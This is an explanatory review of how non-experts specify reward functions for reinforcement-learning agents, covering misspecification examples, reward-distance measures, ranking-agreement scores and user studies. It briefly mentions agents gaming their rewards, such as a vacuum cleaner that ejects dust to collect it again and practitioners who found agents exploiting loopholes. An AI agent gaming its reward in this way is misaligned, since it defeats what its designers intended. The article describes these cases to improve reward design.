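# How non-experts specify rewards for AI agents: the interfaces and the evidence on whether they lead to better rewards

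## Reward functions and why non-experts are asked to specify them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. Engineers usually write the reward function, the rule that produces the score, but the people who know what the agent should do are often others, such as a patient with diabetes, a commuter in a self-driving car or a householder with a kitchen robot. Researchers have therefore built interfaces that let people with no training in reinforcement learning write, tune, choose or indirectly teach a reward function. Many experiments on these interfaces recruited trained practitioners instead, or simulated people with software, which makes it harder to tell whether non-experts end up with better rewards.

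### How an agent learns from reward

The agent acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, meaning everything about the situation that bears on its choice. It takes an action, the action leads to a new state, and the reward function assigns a number to what happened. The record of states and actions over time is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

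G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99 but only 2 when γ is 0.5, so an agent with a low discount factor gains little by planning ahead. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to get the highest expected return it can.

A toy problem called Hungry-Thirsty recurs throughout this literature. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced it on a 6 by 6 grid, and *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues) later reduced the grid to 4 by 4. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the paths between them. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves one cell, eats or drinks. Eating works only at the food and only while the agent is not thirsty. The agent is hungry unless it ate on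 the previous step. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric, which measures what the designer cares about, is the number of steps the agent spends without hunger. It can differ from the reward used in training.

A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty. The table shows three such functions, the last invented for illustration.

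| Reward function | Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task metric itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best found by Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Invented example | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The task metric alone can be a poor reward because an agent that starts out knowing nothing may wander for a long time before it eats, and until then every step earns zero. Singh and colleagues searched through 3,240 reward functions and found that this kind of reward did very poorly, while the best one slightly penalised thirst. In Booth and colleagues' version of the task, however, all the available learning algorithms could learn from the task metric alone. How much extra guidance a reward must give depends on the learning algorithm, so someone who knows only the task cannot judge how much to include.

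Most reward functions in this field have the same form as these, a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a reward feature, a quantity the system can measure in state s, and each w is the weight that multiplies it. In Hungry-Thirsty, the features are the four combinations, each equal to 1 when it holds and 0 otherwise. For a robot arm that carries a utensil across a kitchen, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used the distance to the stove, the distance to a person, how directly the arm points at that person, and the clearance below an overhead rack. Once the features are fixed, specifying a reward means choosing the weights.

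### What a wrong reward does

When food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the small grid, an agent that maximises the invented reward in the table stays at the water and scores nothing on the task metric. This happens even though the reward looks sensible, with being fed rated best, having drunk second best, and lacking both bad. If the agent leaves the water and reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it earns 4.5 on the way, about 10 from roughly ten steps of eating, and −9 on the thirsty walk back, which totals about 5.5 over 28 steps. It could earn up to 14 by staying at the water and drinking for the same 28 steps. The trip also goes this well only about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power).

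Singh and colleagues saw this with some of their reward functions, which kept the agent free of thirst far longer than the best one did but left it mostly hungry. Performance peaked when the reward for being hungry and thirsty was 0.04 lower than the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, and only differences close to 0.04 beat rewards that ignored thirst. Booth and colleagues found that trained practitioners make the same mistake.

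A reward can also fail because it leaves something out. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues imagine an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while preferring dirt paths to grass. Her training grounds contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and when the robot later meets lava it may drive straight in. They suggest treating a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. They also cite a known failure in which the reward is based on the wrong quantity. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust can eject the dust and collect it again.

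Errors in weighting are harder to spot, because each number looks reasonable by itself. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car whose return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car, though few passengers would. To reverse the order, the crash penalty has to exceed 90, or 990 if the crash risk is one in a hundred. Whoever sets the penalty is therefore deciding, openly or not, how much risk a trip is worth.

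Mistakes in a reward function are more serious in medicine. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, notes that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge. It also advises against expressing absolute clinical prohibitions as large penalties, since enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design for treatment decisions, reports that small changes in weights can produce very different policies. Hospitals cannot discover these effects by letting the agent experiment on patients.

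### Who knows the goal and who can write it down

In practice, two people share the work of specifying a reward. Muslimani and colleagues describe a domain expert, who knows the task but typically lacks expertise in reinforcement learning, and a practitioner, who turns the expert's preferences and constraints into a reward function. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, still call reward design "a process largely restricted to experts". Dividing the work this way is slow, and it fails for household products because no practitioner is available. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) describes a wheeled robot that finds misplaced things around the home. Users differ in how they want it to behave, often for reasons its designers cannot know before it ships.

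Designers can ask users what they want, but users seldom answer with a weighted sum. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) records what people said about how far a robot's hand should stay from a stove. Seven wanted more distance as the stove got hotter. Another wanted at least half the width of the countertop whenever the stove was on. Someone else wanted the hand out of range of the heat and added, "Past a certain distance, I don't care where the robot is." These instructions are clear, but a single weight on distance captures none of them, because it keeps rewarding the robot for moving further away, whatever the temperature. Unless someone builds a better feature, the reward will leave these preferences out.

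Other wishes have no obvious measurement. Shi and Knox start from what a passenger might say, such as "avoid tolls" or "drive smoothly", and ask why each wish matters until they reach a basic objective. They then look for something measurable to stand in for that objective. "Avoid tolls" comes down to trip cost, which is easily measured in dollars, but "drive smoothly" comes down to passenger discomfort, which needs a stand-in such as a satisfaction score. An agent may learn to raise a stand-in without serving the objective behind it.

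People also have limited attention. Merker and colleagues describe someone who teaches a robot to carry a knife through a cluttered kitchen and reliably avoids the hot stovetop, but does not consistently keep the knife away from every person. Quick testing would expose such gaps, but testing is often slow. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports that with detailed simulations of human muscles and bones, each change to the reward can take 12 to 72 hours of training, and the resulting differences may be subtle.

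Another reason to involve the people affected is that reward weights set trade-offs between outcomes that matter to different people, such as speed and continuity of care. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* therefore recommends that studies document who chose the objective and whose outcomes count. An easier interface lets more people make that choice, but it doesn't determine whose choice should prevail when they disagree.

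### Routes from a person to a reward

There are six ways to get from what a person wants to a reward function, or at least to an agent that behaves as if it had the right one.

- Writing it: the person sets the numbers or writes the code directly, as in the Hungry-Thirsty study by Booth and colleagues.
- Tuning it against examples: the person adjusts weights and checks whether the draft ranks sample trajectories correctly, which Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had practitioners do for a simulated moon lander with eight features.
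- Comparing clips: the person repeatedly picks the better of two short videos and software infers a reward from the answers, the method of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017).
- Rating or ranking: the person grades clips one at a time, as in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), or puts several behaviours in order, a technique that *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes as accessible to users at any level of expertise.
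- Picking among trained behaviours: the person watches what finished agents do and keeps the one that suits.
- Conversation: the person explains in ordinary language what they want and a language model asks questions or, as in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), writes the reward code.

Writing a reward function requires understanding how rewards add up over time. People can avoid this by comparing clips of the agent's behavior instead, but the software then relies on an assumption about what each choice means. If that assumption is wrong, the resulting reward will be wrong even though the person made no visible mistake.

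### Who takes part in the experiments

Here, a non-expert is a person without training in reinforcement learning, even if they know the task well. A practitioner is someone who works with or studies reinforcement learning. A simulated user is a program that answers in a person's place.

An "expert" in these studies may be an expert in the task or in reinforcement learning. Booth and colleagues recruited 30 practitioners as experts, but a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, and seven were advanced undergraduates. In the moon lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, all 11 practitioners held advanced degrees, and the "domain expert" whose preferences the practitioners tried to match was one of the researchers. *MyoInteract* (2026) tested a slider-based tool for setting up simulations of human movement. Of its 12 participants, eight were novices in reinforcement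 learning, three were intermediate and one was an expert.

Simulated users usually start from a ground-truth reward, which the researchers write down and treat as correct. The simplest kind in *B-Pref* (2021) adds up this reward over each of two clips and always prefers the clip with the higher total. People are less consistent, so *B-Pref* also includes versions that answer with some randomness, that flip an answer with a fixed probability to imitate mistakes, or that give more weight to the end of a clip. A newer kind uses a language model. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays a person with a fixed list of preferences and answers a robot's questions, under instructions never to invent other preferences.

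Practitioners' failures are more likely than their successes to carry over to non-experts. If practitioners fail at a task on a 4 by 4 grid, people with less training would probably fail too. Booth and colleagues point to earlier work in which non-experts, like the practitioners in their own study, judged each moment by itself and ignored how rewards accumulate. But a practitioner who does well with a tool that displays returns and pseudocode may be relying on knowledge that non-experts lack.

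Another problem with simulated users is that they have a definite reward function from the outset, and real people may not. Users of the home robot in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* try out behaviours partly to discover what they prefer, which a simulated user with fixed preferences never has to do. The simulation can also favour the method being tested. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) aims to help stakeholders specify rewards for insulin dosing, highway driving and pandemic lockdowns, but all the preferences it used came from a ground-truth reward or a language model. In the ground-truth tests, the learning method assumed the same formula for preferences that had generated the answers, and real people's preferences may not follow that formula.

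In direct comparisons, human answers have sometimes worked better than simulated ones and sometimes worse. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, human answers were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient on most of the simulated robot tasks. They did clearly better on one task, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favour a robot that stood upright. This evidence is limited, because each task had only one training run with human answers, and an author of the paper supplied those answers on two tasks. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one of its comparison methods performed much worse with simulated answers than with human ones, and concluded that the two "should not be treated interchangeably".

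Some experiments study real people but give them the goal. Merker and colleagues, for example, followed their simulations with a study in which they gave participants a ground-truth reward to work from. This tests whether people can convey a goal they already hold in explicit form, but a householder with a new robot also has to work out the goal.

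## How studies decide whether one reward is better than another

Researchers compare rewards in five main ways. They train an agent on each reward and score its policy on the task metric, measure how far each reward is from a ground-truth reward, or check whether each reward ranks trajectories as a person does. They also let people choose between the resulting behaviours, or ask them how easy the interface was and how confident they feel. These measures can give conflicting results, since a reward that closely matches someone's wishes may still be hard for an agent to learn from, and people may find an interface easy even when it produces a bad reward.

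What a study can test also depends on who sets the goal. If researchers give participants a goal, they can score every reward against it. When Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners to choose between rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, for example, they supplied an expert ranking, generated from the task metric, of 12 trajectories. Such a study tests whether people can use an interface to express a given goal accurately, but not whether they choose good goals. Participants who are given a ranking that places a parked car above one that crashes on one trip in ten don't have to decide how much crash risk to accept for the sake of completing a trip.

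### The trained policy's score

The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward and see how well it does the task. The result depends on how researchers define success. In their moon lander study, Muslimani and colleagues counted a landing as a success if at least one leg touched the target pad. They averaged the results of 125 landings for each reward, with five training runs, five saved versions of the policy per run and five landings per version. For Hungry-Thirsty, they had used both the final score and the area under the learning curve, which also reflects how quickly the policy learns.

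*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this test can make a reward that matches the user's wishes look bad, if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and can make a reward that doesn't match them look perfect. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as it should, but if something blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the user's least favourite state.

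In small worlds, researchers can compute the best policy for a reward exactly, so they don't mistake a failure of learning for a flaw in the reward. Booth and colleagues did this to check the rewards that their 30 experts wrote. Most realistic tasks are too large for this. The test also needs a task metric, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge is often hard to specify.

### Distance from a ground-truth reward

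If researchers have a ground-truth reward, they can compare a learned reward with it directly, without training an agent. They can't simply subtract one set of numbers from the other, because multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that a reward made of tiny numbers is very close to its own negative, although the two favour opposite behaviour.

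Hints to the agent cause a similar problem. Designers often speed up learning with potential-based shaping, which adds a term to the reward r for moving from state s to state s′:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives a number to each state, such as closeness to the goal. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher Φ and loses reward when it moves back, so the hints change the reward at every step but not the best policy. A useful distance between reward functions therefore must not change when such hints are added.

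Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), does this in two stages. It first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping has raised the reward for entering s′, it has also lowered the average reward for leaving s′ by an amount that cancels the increase. The second stage converts the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Rescaling either reward does not change the distance.

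Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one limits how much an agent can lose by training on the learned reward. The guarantee holds only if the comparison covers the moves that trained agents will make. To show how it can fail, they built a reward called Mirage for a simple maze. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. When they sampled moves from an agent acting at random, which rarely reaches that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, compared with 0.069 for a reward learned from preferences. Yet agents trained on Mirage got an average return of −30.4 by the true reward, against −5.6 for agents trained on the preference-based reward and −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. When the researchers mixed random moves with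 an expert's, the distances became 0.397 for Mirage and 0.057 for the preference-based reward, which correctly ranked Mirage as worse.

Later measures address other weaknesses. EPIC averages over moves that may be physically impossible, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that learned rewards are inaccurate for such moves because they lie outside the training data. Its own measure, DARD, stays closer to possible moves. Skalse and colleagues developed the STARC family of measures, which guarantee that a small distance means a small worst-case loss and that a large distance means a large loss is possible. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and the loss from training on the wrong reward was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

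These measures are harder to use outside small environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of about 0.9 between two rewards whose true distance was zero, although the estimates still put the candidates in the expected order. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) report in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when researchers can sample only a small share of the possible moves. For example, a 10 by 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between cells, but an agent that steps one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The alternative they propose is less affected by unsampled moves.

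All of these distances need a ground-truth reward, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. Researchers can therefore use them with simulated users or assigned goals, but not with people who have never written their reward down. When there is no ground-truth reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning rewards by several methods and trusting the largest group of rewards that agree. But methods that share a mistake would also produce rewards that agree.

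### Agreement with a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in their 2025 paper, needs only a person's ranking of some trajectories. The ranking can be partial, as long as it contains no cycles. For each pair that the person compared, researchers check which trajectory has the higher return under the reward, and then compute a standard measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau-b:

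TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this score with the car from the previous section. Its reward is 10 for the safe trip, 4 on average for the gamble with a 10% risk of a crash, 0 for staying parked and −50 for the crash. A person who prefers staying parked to the gamble, but otherwise ranks the options the same way, matches the reward's order on five of the six pairs and reverses it on one. The score is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

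With a crash penalty of 90, the gamble ties with the parked car, and the score is 5/√(5 × 6), or about 0.91. Any larger penalty gives a perfect score of 1.

That perfect score covers only the outcomes in the ranking. With a penalty of 100, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred still gets a reward of 8.9, far above the 0 for a parked car. Someone who finds that risk unacceptable would not learn about the problem from the perfect score, because nobody asked them to rank that car.

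Some changes to a reward leave the score as it was. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in tasks that go on forever, it stays the same when designers multiply the reward by a positive number or add a constant to it. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, but only if the trajectories in each compared pair start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. The reason is that the shaping terms cancel along the way, and only the one for the starting state s₀ remains:

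G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

If both trajectories start in the same place, their returns shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If they start in different places, a designer can choose a Φ that reverses the order. Muslimani and colleagues therefore fixed the starting position, the food and the water when they generated their 12 trajectories.

The restriction to endless tasks matters too. Suppose a safe trip takes 20 steps, the parked car sits for 100 steps, and a designer adds 1 to the reward at every step. Without discounting, the safe trip's return rises from 10 to 30 and the parked car's from 0 to 100, so parking now ranks first.

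People can rank only a limited number of trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how few are enough. They scored 54 Hungry-Thirsty rewards on small sets of trajectories and compared the scores with those from a set of 1,200. The average rank correlation was 0.80 with 10 trajectories, 0.83 with 12, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. These results are encouraging, but they come from one toy task. The rankings also came from the task metric, which is perfectly consistent, and people's rankings would probably be noisier.

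The choice of trajectories matters as well as their number. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, and took theirs from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a ground-truth reward over 500 trajectories, which they collected while training an agent on the ground truth. An agent trained on a faulty reward may do things that never occurred during that training, and the coefficient would not reflect them. EPIC had the same problem with Mirage.

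### What people choose and what they report

Asking people to choose between the behaviours of trained agents requires no task metric, ground-truth reward or prior ranking. Of the five yardsticks, it best suits someone who is still working out what they want. But researchers must first train an agent on every reward, so an agent may again perform badly because of the learning algorithm rather than the reward. People also see only the situations in the clips, so they have no basis for judging how the agents would behave in others. Gleave and colleagues observe that any test that treats a reward as a black box can predict behaviour only for the moves that occur during the test.

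Questionnaires measure how people experience an interface. The standard one, NASA-TLX, covers mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Muslimani and colleagues used a version with a 1-to-7 scale in their Hungry-Thirsty study and added questions about confidence and how helpful the feedback was. The answers help to show whether people would tolerate an interface, but they are weak evidence about the reward, because people may not be able to tell how well they did. In the moon lander study, participants filled in the questionnaire right after tuning the weights, so any sense of success came from the feedback on screen, not from watching an agent trained on their final reward.

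Measures of effort can also leave out work that someone else did. Muslimani and colleagues recorded how long practitioners took to choose a reward in Hungry-Thirsty, but acknowledge that this excludes the time spent producing the expert's ranking. A non-expert working alone would have to produce the ranking as well as choose the reward.

### Why the answer depends on the learner

Even when the task metric is agreed, which of two rewards is better may depend on the agent that learns from them. Booth and colleagues tested this by training agents on 5,196 rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They generated the rewards by giving each of the four numbers in the reward one of nine values between −1 and 1, then dropped those that plainly gave the agent an incentive to stay at the water.

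They trained agents on every reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, ten times per setting, for 2,000 episodes of 200 steps each time. They varied the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience changes the agent's estimates. They scored each reward by the number of hunger-free steps over all of training, so slow learning lowered the score. Training took longer with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which are more complex, so they tested only 107 rewards with these algorithms. Experts had written those rewards during the user study, and all 107 favoured the right behaviour at least when food and water were close together.

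Booth and colleagues then ranked the rewards in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
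| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

Knowing which rewards worked well in one setting barely helped predict which would work well in another. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further training runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged between about 87,000 and 102,000 hunger-free steps out of a possible 400,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average was between about 5,000 and 20,000.

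The correlations probably overstate the effect somewhat, because with ten runs per reward, each ranking is partly due to chance, which pulls correlations towards zero. In the most extreme case, a reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the test 30 times, the gap shrank but remained clear. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best under a given reward, so those comparisons reflect both ease of learning and a change of goal. The learning-rate comparison doesn't have this problem, and its correlation was still only 0.11.

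Booth and colleagues call the underlying problem reward overfitting. They define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M(r, D) be the average task metric of agents that learn from reward r in a set of contexts D, and let D₁ be the few contexts that a designer has tried. The reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁) but M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

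r₁ does better than the other reward where the designer tested it, but worse across the wider range. Whether a reward counts as overfit therefore depends on how wide a range D the researchers have in mind.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence beyond small grids. It tested 100 values of an algorithm setting against 100 values of a reward weight on the moon lander task, and the best choice of one depended on the other, to varying degrees. Tuning both together significantly beat the baseline on two of four simulated tasks and was competitive on the other two.

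Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain one way this can happen, in work on language models. A reward can put every pair of answers in the right order and yet give almost the same number to all the answers a model is likely to produce, which leaves the model little to learn from. They proved that a lower bound on training time rises as the variance of these numbers shrinks, increasing tenfold when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. The same reward can separate one model's likely answers well and another's badly, so different models need different rewards. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also depends only on order, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn quickly.

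Whether one reward is better than another thus depends partly on the learner, and an interface study that uses only one algorithm to train agents on participants' rewards measures how well the rewards suit that algorithm. Muslimani and colleagues reduced this dependence in Hungry-Thirsty by averaging over three algorithms and many settings. One of their rewards was the task metric multiplied by ten, so it represented the goal about as faithfully as a reward can. Agents trained on it averaged about 50 hunger-free steps per episode, with a standard deviation of 34, while the best possible policy averages about 96. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one that states the true goal and one that they treat as a setting of the learning algorithm and adjust to help it learn.

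## Writing rewards and goals by hand

The most direct way to specify a reward function is to write down its numbers, and even trained people often get them wrong. When Booth and colleagues watched 30 practitioners write rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, 53% submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. Two studies from 2025 asked people, most of whom had little or no training, to write rewards or goals for simple robot tasks. The share of correct answers ranged from 18% to 73%, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to write and how they marked it.

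### How experts write a reward

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year, and 22 of them had refined it by trial and error. Most judged their reward function by watching the agent trained on it, and only two scored example trajectories. Seven had caught their agent exploiting a loophole in the reward function.

In the observation study, each of the 30 participants had an hour to work in a coding notebook. They chose the four Hungry-Thirsty rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained at least three agents while thinking aloud. The designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The notebook plotted the number of steps without hunger in each episode, so participants could see the task metric as they worked, which designers of real systems often can't. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 by 6 grid, so the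 other 18 used the 4 by 4 grid.

Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it scored as high on the task metric as any policy could. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The notebook moved the food and water at random for each new agent, and a third of the possible layouts put them in opposite corners. Someone who trained three agents therefore had about a 30% chance of never seeing the hardest layout.

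The study also found that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfit their reward to a learning algorithm or its settings. The other 8 of the 30 experts were left out because this analysis covered only those who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Experts counted as overfitting if they had tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant tried a reward that gave DDQN agents 138,092 hunger-free steps out of a million, then submitted one that gave them 1,031. The test for overfitting is loose, because one discarded reward that does much better with one algorithm is enough.

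All but one of the 30 participants added hints to the reward, although none of the available algorithms needed them. Practitioners seem to do this by habit. In the moon lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, 10 of 11 participants also chose rewards given throughout the flight over rewards given mainly at the end.

### Scoring each situation by how good it looks

Most of the experts (83%) judged how good each of the four situations was and gave the better ones higher rewards. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty, and −1 to being both. The best policy for that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

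But an agent maximises its total reward, not the score of any one situation. Suppose a designer sets the reward at −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.9 for hungry only, 0.95 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The order is sensible. In a simplified calculation that ignores discounting, an agent that stays at the water is thirsty on about one step in ten and hungry throughout, so its average reward per step is

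0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.71

Now suppose the agent eats for ten steps, walks five steps to the water while thirsty, and walks five steps back. Its average is

(10 × 1 + 5 × (−1) + 5 × 0.9) / 20 ≈ 0.48

The agent that never eats gets the higher reward. Being hungry lowers its reward by only 0.1 per step compared with the ideal, while every trip to the food ends in a walk during which the agent is thirsty and loses more.

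Punishing the worst state more heavily is the natural repair, but it makes the problem worse. With −5 in place of −1, staying at the water earns an average reward of 0.31 and the eating cycle earns −0.53. Lowering the reward for being only hungry does work. When that reward is below about 0.54, the eating cycle earns the higher average, even though the four situations are still in the same order. Ranking the situations correctly is therefore not enough, because which behavior earns more depends on the gaps between the rewards and on how long the agent spends in each situation.

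The distance between food and water matters for the same reason. By this calculation, the participant's reward of −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1 favours eating when the food is five steps from the water (0.33 against 0.17) but not when it is nine steps away (0.13 against 0.17). This helps explain why so many rewards passed when the food and water were in adjacent corners and failed when they were in opposite corners.

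Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this didn't always help. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. That expert still submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

### A table of scores for people without training

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people outside AI find it easier to write a reward or a goal. It used three small simulated tasks: a robot that carries a suitcase through a workspace, a robot that stacks blocks, and a battery-powered car that collects and drops off a passenger. Six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", describe each world, and the agent has four or five actions, including one that ends the task.

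To write a reward, participants filled in a table with a row for each fact and a column for each action. Whenever the agent takes an action, it earns the scores in that column for every fact that is true at the time:

R(s, a) = sum of R(f, a) over all facts f that are true in state s

If the table cell for "the robot is holding the suitcase" and "exit the task" contains 50, the agent earns 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase. To write a goal, participants instead listed the facts that should be true at the end of the task.

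Tables can express more than goals can. A goal can't specify a detour, because the paper defines the best plan as the shortest one that reaches the goal. Rani and colleagues also argue that anyone with a correct goal can turn it into a correct table by giving the exit action the same positive score for each fact in the goal. This method can fail because the table adds up the scores, so an agent is rewarded for meeting only part of the goal. Suppose each fact scores 1, one of two facts is already true, and the other would take seven more steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gets 1 for exiting immediately and only about 0.96 for completing the goal first.

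The researchers recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Fifteen wrote specifications and 15 read them. Most had never taken an AI course, but five of the 15 writers had, and three writers rated their knowledge of AI as advanced or expert. For each of the three tasks, each writer watched a video of the robot and then wrote both a goal and a reward table that would reproduce its behaviour, which gave 45 answers in each format. A reward counted as correct if the best behaviour under it matched the video. The researchers marked goals by comparing them with a correct list of facts, and allowed extra facts that were also true at the end.

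Rani and colleagues expected people to do better with goals than with reward tables, but in the main study 47% of the reward tables were correct and only 18% of the goals. The usual mistake with goals was to include a condition that was true only partway through the task. People wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, though it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video, and this made the goal impossible to achieve. Including that step in a reward table does less harm, since the robot just gets some points for picking the suitcase up.

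Two follow-up studies removed the gap.

| Study | Answers per format | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45, from 15 people | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also show when facts become false | 15, from 5 people | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts alone, suitcase task only | 15, from 15 people | 67% | 67% |

The main result is weak evidence that rewards are easier to write than goals. When the videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, most of the five participants wrote correct goals, though that is a very small sample. The marking also favoured rewards. A reward table counted as correct even if it allowed other behaviours that were just as good as the one in the video, while a goal that left out a needed fact counted as wrong. Without those ambiguous tables, the share of correct rewards falls from 47% to 38%.

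Rani and colleagues conclude from the version without action columns that the columns helped people write rewards. The results don't clearly support this, since people got 67% right without the columns and 47% right with them. But the version without the columns covered only the suitcase task, which may have been the easiest of the three.

Writing a reward table took more effort than writing a goal. In the main study, mental demand averaged 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and writing rewards took about 80% longer. Most participants (87%) found goals easier, even though they got far fewer of them right, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the interface that produced more errors.

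The other 15 participants did the reverse task. They saw a finished goal or reward table and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards (guessing would give 33%), and took about as long with each. Reading a table seems much easier than writing one, but this task makes reading look easier than it is, because a person can often rule out the two wrong videos without working out exactly what the table implies.

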